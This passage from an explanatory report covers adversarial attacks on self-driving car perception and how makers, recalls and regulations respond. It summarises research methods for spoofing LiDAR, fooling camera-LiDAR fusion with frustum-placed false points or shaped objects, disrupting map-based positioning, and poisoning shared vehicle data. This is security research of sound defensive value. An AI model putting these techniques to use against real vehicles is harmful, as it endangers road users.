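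It is also unrealistic to assume that the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose that heavy spray makes both sensors miss the object in 0.1% of cases, while each still misses 1% overall. Both then miss it in about 0.11% of cases, 11 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. An attacker who finds something that affects several sensors at once can deliberately make them fail together.

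### Attacks on combined sensors

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged the assumption that an attacker cannot mislead all the sensors at once. They used an object's shape, which affects both the camera's image and the LiDAR's points. An attacker can simulate both sensors and follow the gradient, as with pictures, to a shape that the combined system no longer detects. The attack requires one physical object and no laser, but Khan and colleagues classify it as white-box, so it may not transfer well to other networks.

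Their review also describes how Zhu and colleagues (2024) used physical objects to mislead camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. Reflective materials such as metal foil can affect radar, so when camera and LiDAR disagree, radar does not necessarily show which is right.

Researchers at Duke University used a more subtle method, called the frustum attack. Random false LiDAR points are easy to reject if the camera shows nothing near them. But a camera picture shows an object's direction much better than its distance. The places where an object would appear inside a given box in the picture form a pyramid with its tip at the camera, and a frustum is a section of that pyramid. If an attacker places false LiDAR points within this region, in front of or behind a real car, they fall inside the car's box in the picture and the two sensors appear to agree.

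The attack changes where a real car seems to be instead of creating a fake one. Miroslav Pajic of Duke told Autonomous Vehicle International that "just a few datapoints" ahead of or behind an object could lead to dangerous decisions. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked on three types of LiDAR-only system and three types of camera-LiDAR fusion, and that three specialised defences did not detect it.

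A car could limit the damage by checking the object's apparent size against its reported distance. For a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres away appears 45 pixels wide. If false points put it at 20 metres, that image would imply a width of only 0.9 metres, which the software could reject. But cars vary in width from about 1.5 to 2.1 metres, so a car that appears 45 pixels wide could be anywhere from 33 to 47 metres away. The check would therefore catch large shifts but miss those within that range. A stereo camera measures distance more directly, and Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) suggests adding this kind of three-dimensional vision. However, repeated patterns can mislead stereo cameras too.

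The frustum attack also depends on placing LiDAR points precisely. The 2025 study by Sato and colleagues lists the attack's physical demonstration at a range of only five metres, and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could draw chosen patterns only on the old VLP-16 LiDAR. The attack reveals a weakness in how fusion software compares sensors, but it may be impractical against cars with newer LiDARs unless someone finds a way to place points accurately on those sensors.

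### What the review of 48 studies found

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven attacked systems that combine sensors, an approach called sensor fusion. In at least three of these, the attackers disrupted the combined result by manipulating just one source of data, such as the LiDAR or GPS. Sixteen studies proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they had demonstrated. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests.

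Seven studies, mostly of research systems, are too few to show either that fusion is secure or that attacks on combined sensors would usually succeed on production cars. The review points out that synchronising attacks on several sensors takes expensive equipment and several kinds of expertise. This difficulty probably deters criminals too.

Khan and colleagues also proposed a combined attack, in which infrared light creates a false pedestrian in the camera image while false points create one at the same place in the LiDAR data. They only simulated it, by pasting pictures of pedestrians and artificial points into recorded scenes. In their example, the system detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car. They acknowledge that real cameras have infrared filters and that real LiDAR spoofing requires precise timing.

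A more basic problem is that the experiment may not have tested fusion. The researchers call the network they attacked, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere in the paper they list it as a network that processes LiDAR data. If it processed only the LiDAR points, the pasted pictures had no effect on its output. The experiment would then show that a LiDAR detector reports a pedestrian when somebody adds pedestrian-shaped points, which is little evidence about fusion. Their general argument is still sound, because software that checks only whether sensors agree will accept a phantom if the sensors agree on it.

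### Maps, other vehicles, or cameras alone

A detailed map gives a car information that an attacker cannot change by putting stickers on a sign. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can slow down even when its camera misses the sign. If the car's sensors report a phantom wall, the map can show that the road should be open there. But the map contains no pedestrians or broken-down lorries, and it may not yet include a sign that road workers put up this morning. The car therefore cannot dismiss an obstacle just because the map does not show it.

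To use the map, the car must also know its own position. Many systems estimate it by finding where the LiDAR's current point cloud best fits the mapped buildings and kerbs. False points can make this estimate wrong, especially where the surroundings have few distinctive shapes. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses a score to identify places where this matching is vulnerable, and reports the first real-world spoofing attack on a robot's self-positioning during a long journey. The GPS rules that kept simulated cars in their lanes also depend on correct position data.

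*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) made the attack less dependent on the surroundings, but the attack requires a LiDAR with a known scan pattern, so timing randomisation should help here too. The paper's own defence suppressed sudden errors in position. Its settings are hard to choose when engineers do not know the route in advance, so it suits a shuttle on a fixed route better than a private car.

Another vehicle can view the scene from a different angle. In a frustum attack, the false points lie along the victim's line of sight to a real vehicle, where the victim's camera cannot easily reveal them. From a car on a side street, the same points would appear well to one side of that vehicle. Other cars can also report a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. For these reasons, Duke University suggests sharing data between vehicles as a possible protection, but this requires trusting information from strangers.

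*From Threat to Trust* describes an attack in which one participant sends slightly altered data. The attack made the victim's system lose objects in 99% of cases, and the attacker did not need to know about any honest vehicle except the victim. The paper's defence, which reduces the influence of untrustworthy data, stopped 94.93% of attacks on particular objects. A digital signature would show which vehicle sent the data, but not whether the data are true.

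A carmaker could let other vehicles add objects to the scene but never remove objects that the car's own sensors have detected. A dishonest participant could then not hide a pedestrian the car had detected, but could still add objects that don't exist. The rule requires the software to keep shared and local detections separate, which is easier with late fusion than with early fusion.

There are good reasons to use cameras alone. Cameras are cheap, show fine detail and are the best sensors for reading signs and traffic lights, so a car needs them anyway. A car without LiDAR is immune to LiDAR spoofing and does not have to resolve conflicts between LiDAR and camera data. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that extra sensors cost more and may open new routes for attackers. The money saved on LiDAR could pay for more cameras with overlapping views, whose images can be compared with each other.

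But those cameras all depend on the same kind of light, work poorly in the dark and may all misinterpret the same pattern. Whole-car camouflage misled networks that already combined six camera views. To hide the camouflaged car from a vehicle that also has LiDAR, an attacker has to defeat a second physical measurement. The expense and precision this requires provide real protection, provided that the vehicle does not ignore the LiDAR when the cameras show an empty road.

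## Responding safely and meeting legal duties

None of the defences described so far stops every attack, so makers have to plan for some attacks to succeed. When a car's cameras and LiDAR give conflicting readings, the car has to act before anyone can find out which is right. It can slow down, stop or request human help. A smart speaker can reject a doubtful command. Afterwards, the maker can study the device's records and update its software.

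### Stopping when in doubt

Suppose a robotaxi's software has weak evidence of a person in the road. Let q be the probability that the person is real, H the cost of hitting a real person, and S the cost of stopping for nobody. Stopping is the better choice when

q · H > (1 − q) · S.

If H is $10 million and S is $100 for the delay, the car should stop whenever q exceeds about one in 100,000. Even if pranksters staged a thousand false alarms for every real pedestrian, the car should stop each time. Attacks that make cars stop are easy to carry out and hard to prevent because they exploit a response the cars should have, as the man who trapped Waymos with cones in Denver did.

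Stopping costs more on a freeway, where another vehicle may hit the stopped car. If one needless stop in 1,000 causes a $10 million collision, S rises to about $10,100, and the car should stop only if q is above about one in 1,000. If an attacker has partly hidden a pedestrian so that q is one in 5,000, the car would stop on a city street but not on a freeway.

Slowing down avoids part of this conflict. A car needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, but only about nine from 30 km/h. A car that slows early also gets more pictures from close range, and can speed up again if the object turns out to be a projection. But a successful hiding attack gives the software no reason to slow down unless another sensor or a map contradicts the camera.

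A drone has no response as simple as pulling over to the kerb, as a car can, because hovering drains the battery and landing may put the drone in water or among people.

### Robotaxis that did not stop

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis, all of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver, because they might enter a closed construction zone and drive through it at speed. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that on six occasions in April its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). It also reported that on 18 May seven more drove between the cones closing off a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to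 an interview with a couple who said their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police following.

Waymo's account mentions no attacker. It gives two causes, which could occur together: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second cause alone could lead a car to drive between the cones even if it had perceived every one correctly.

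Waymo's cars have stopped for protesters' cones on city streets and driven past road workers' cones on a freeway. More caution would have helped on the freeway, but it would also make the protesters' method more effective. The recall's software update makes the cars more cautious by recognising construction zones better, ranking them above other hazards, and slowing the car when it may be in one. Someone might now be able to slow robotaxis on a freeway by putting out a few cones, though the recall report does not specify how much evidence of a construction zone the software needs.

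Two other Waymo recalls concern how the cars responded more than what they perceived. Cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A test that measured only whether the network recognised water and buses would have missed both faults. The school-bus fault suggests another kind of attack, since someone who cannot hide a hazard may only need to make the car respond as if the hazard were over.

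### Handing over to a person

The new UN rules on automated driving distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from systems that don't, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. If that person doesn't respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, which will often mean stopping. An attacker who can trigger such a request while the driver is asleep can therefore stop the car.

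A handover also takes time. Sato's team used an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds for drivers watching the road, and a car at 100 km/h travels 69 metres in that time. A driver who is reading will need longer. The rules require the car to check that the driver is awake and correctly seated. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, notes that driver-monitoring systems work less well in some lighting and with some eyewear. This check can therefore fail for some of the same reasons as the road-facing cameras.

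A pattern designed to mislead a network will rarely mislead remote staff looking at the same picture. Staff can help a car that has already stopped, but not one two seconds from a collision. Their number also limits how many cars they can help at once. If 60 cars an hour need help for ten minutes each, ten helpers are busy on average. If protesters stop 60 cars in the same minute, those ten helpers need an hour to free them all.

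One legal requirement could make it easier to immobilize a self-driving vehicle deliberately. The draft global rules require a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless "a road safety agent", such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that in many parts of the United States such an agent may be far away. Someone who deliberately bumped into a robotaxi might keep it there until an agent arrived.

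A smart speaker can refuse a doubtful order to unlock a door without doing much harm, but if it refuses a doubtful request to call an ambulance, someone could die. The maker needs separate rules for different commands, because a single threshold for accepting them would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

### Finding out about an attack

An amendment to the global rules requires recording camera pictures from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A car at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, so the recording could show a sticker or projection that caused a crash. But if only serious events trigger a recording, a phantom that merely makes a car brake will leave no pictures.

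Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants companies to report more than crashes, including each time a car asks a person to take over, brings itself to a safe stop or uses remote assistance, along with the distance driven. These figures could reveal attacks that cause no damage. If a fleet made 1,000 unexplained stops a month, spread randomly over 10,000 junctions, the chance of five or more at even one junction would be less than one in a thousand. Such a cluster would therefore suggest a local cause, which could be an attack but could also be a low sun or a confusing sign.

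Reporting rules may miss attacks on perception. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have makers report any cybersecurity threat they identify to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's computers. A sticker on a road sign can make a car misread the sign without anyone tampering with its computers. A maker could reasonably conclude that it does not have to report the sticker as a cybersecurity threat, although it might have to report a resulting crash.

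### What an update can repair

Waymo began installing the construction-zone update on 16 June and finished by 29 June. It could move this fast because it owns every affected car. Even so, six weeks had passed since the Bay Area incidents. Its quickest protection was to restrict freeway driving, which it did following a meeting held the day after the incidents. A company that sells cars to private owners cannot so easily keep those cars off a road.

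Waymo had also restricted freeway driving after the April incidents, until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to freeway closures. A month later, its cars entered construction zones in a different way. Fixing one cause of an error can leave others that an attacker will look for.

A software update can retrain a network, change how many detections a tracker needs, or require a PIN for the garage door. It cannot replace a smart speaker's microphones or add pulse fingerprinting to a LiDAR whose hardware does not support it. It also cannot enable a car to tell a protester's traffic cone from a road worker's, because the cones may be identical.

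### What a carmaker has to prove

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the main law on vehicle cybersecurity in the countries that apply it, including EU countries. Before a carmaker can sell a new type of vehicle there, an authority must approve its cybersecurity management system (its procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risks). The carmaker must also assess the risks to that vehicle type, test its protective measures and, at least once a year, report on its monitoring.

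The regulation's list of threats does not name adversarial examples, but it does include manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by using a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor. Aiming a laser at a LiDAR is fairly similar. An altered road sign is harder to fit into this category because the attacker never touches the vehicle.

Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to organise this work. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, describe possible attacks, and rate each one by impact and feasibility. To rate feasibility, they can consider the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment the attacker needs. They would rate an attack with a traffic cone as highly feasible with a modest impact, and one with an optimised sticker that causes a crash as less feasible with a severe impact. The standard does not prescribe particular defences, and a company may accept a risk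 if it records its reasons.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a stereo camera misjudging a fence because its bars repeat. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so if somebody projects the same repeating pattern onto a vehicle to mislead the camera, ISO/SAE 21434 applies instead. The same change to the stereo software might fix both problems, but if a carmaker has separate safety and security teams, each may consider the weakness the other's responsibility.

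ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar safety reasoning to AI components. Under this specification, the developer defines safety requirements for the component, justifies the training and test data, and argues from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence could include robust accuracy or certified bounds, but the developer still has to show that these figures are relevant to a vehicle on the road.

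### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is a regulation under a 1958 agreement, for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft of this regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The earliest it could take effect and bind carmakers is the end of January 2027.

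The other version is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is then expected to start bringing all or part of the regulation into national law, or to give written reasons if it cannot. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

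Under the UN rules, a maker must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in the conditions it was designed for. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on this argument, the maker's safety management, and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The rules also require an automated system to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard could be demanding for adversarial examples, since a careful person stops at a stop sign even if it has small stickers on it. It would be easier to meet when a projected image of a pedestrian also makes human drivers brake.

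The same rules require vehicles to avoid unreasonable disruption of traffic, so a maker cannot satisfy them with a car that stops whenever its perception is uncertain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance that the UK proposed in April 2026 to clarify that ordinary manoeuvres, such as waiting to turn, are acceptable even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. A car that a protester has immobilised for half an hour is a harder case. It disrupts traffic, but its maker could argue that driving on would have been unreasonable.

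### EU rules for AI and connected products

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that use "adversarial examples", the Act's term for inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not specify how many attacks a system must resist.

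Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle laws. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most smart speakers are not high-risk systems, so Article 15 does not apply to them either. The Act's high-risk category for biometrics also excludes face recognition that only confirms the identity of a phone's owner.

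The EU has also postponed these duties through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

For phones, speakers and home cameras, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act matters more. It excludes cars covered by the EU's vehicle-safety rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products based on a risk assessment, protect them against unauthorised access and normally provide security updates for at least five years, though some households will keep a speaker for longer.

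The Act also forbids makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Researchers have shown publicly since 2017 that microphones accept ultrasonic commands, so a customer might argue that a new speaker with this weakness breaks the law. The maker could reply that a vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively in practical conditions, and that an attack from two metres away does not qualify. The Act's binding requirements do not mention adversarial examples, so a regulator or court would have to decide.

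The official US reference on these attacks is NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It covers adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences against altered inputs, and warns that they reduce accuracy or require more computing. It also notes that stronger attacks have broken many published defences. A supplier that claims complete protection is therefore claiming more than the guide presents as achievable at present.

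### Process rules or fixed tests

The table compares what these documents require.

| Document | Does it address adversarial inputs? | Does it set a measurable pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Not by name; lists sensor manipulation | No; approval of procedures and risk assessment |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Only if the maker's own analysis identifies them | No; a process |
| ISO 21448 | No, it excludes attacks | The maker sets its own criteria |
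| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mainly concerns errors without an attacker | The maker sets its own criteria |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Through general duties to detect and respond to hazards | Mostly no; a safety case and monitoring |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, by name | No; an "appropriate" level |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not by name in its binding requirements | No; duties based on risk, with deadlines for reporting |
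| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes, in detail | No; voluntary guidance |

A supplier's claim that its product complies with one of these documents therefore does not show that the product resists any particular attack. A buyer needs to see the risk assessment or safety case behind the claim and check which attacks it covers.

Lawmakers have good reasons to prefer process rules. If a law specified one sticker pattern, makers could train their networks to recognise it and remain vulnerable to others. Networks also change with every update, so approval test results may soon be out of date. For this reason, Consumer Reports supports requiring both a safety management system and a safety case, but warns that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

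The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that process rules set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of whoever applies them. It points out that the rules do not say how many scenarios a maker must test or how to measure the performance of a careful human driver. Its members have an interest in this argument, because they also oppose government review before sale and worry that detailed safety documents could be used against them in court. But Consumer Reports, which usually wants stricter rules than carmakers, also asks for objective criteria. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for self-driving vehicles and another 20% supported it somewhat.

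A fixed test would at least give buyers an upper limit on how often a car fails. If a car stops for a stickered sign in all 59 test runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time in those conditions. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure. Neither result applies to a new sticker pattern, so the tester would have to design new patterns for each car and keep them secret until the test.

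Tests of how a car responds to a sensor error would go out of date more slowly than tests of particular attack patterns, because the result does not depend on how an attacker would produce the error. A tester could blind one sensor and check whether the car still stops short of a dummy pedestrian, or feed the sensor a false obstacle and measure how long the car stays stationary. A regulator could set limits for both, so that a maker could not pass with a car that stops for everything. Process rules would still have to cover attacks that nobody has thought to simulate.
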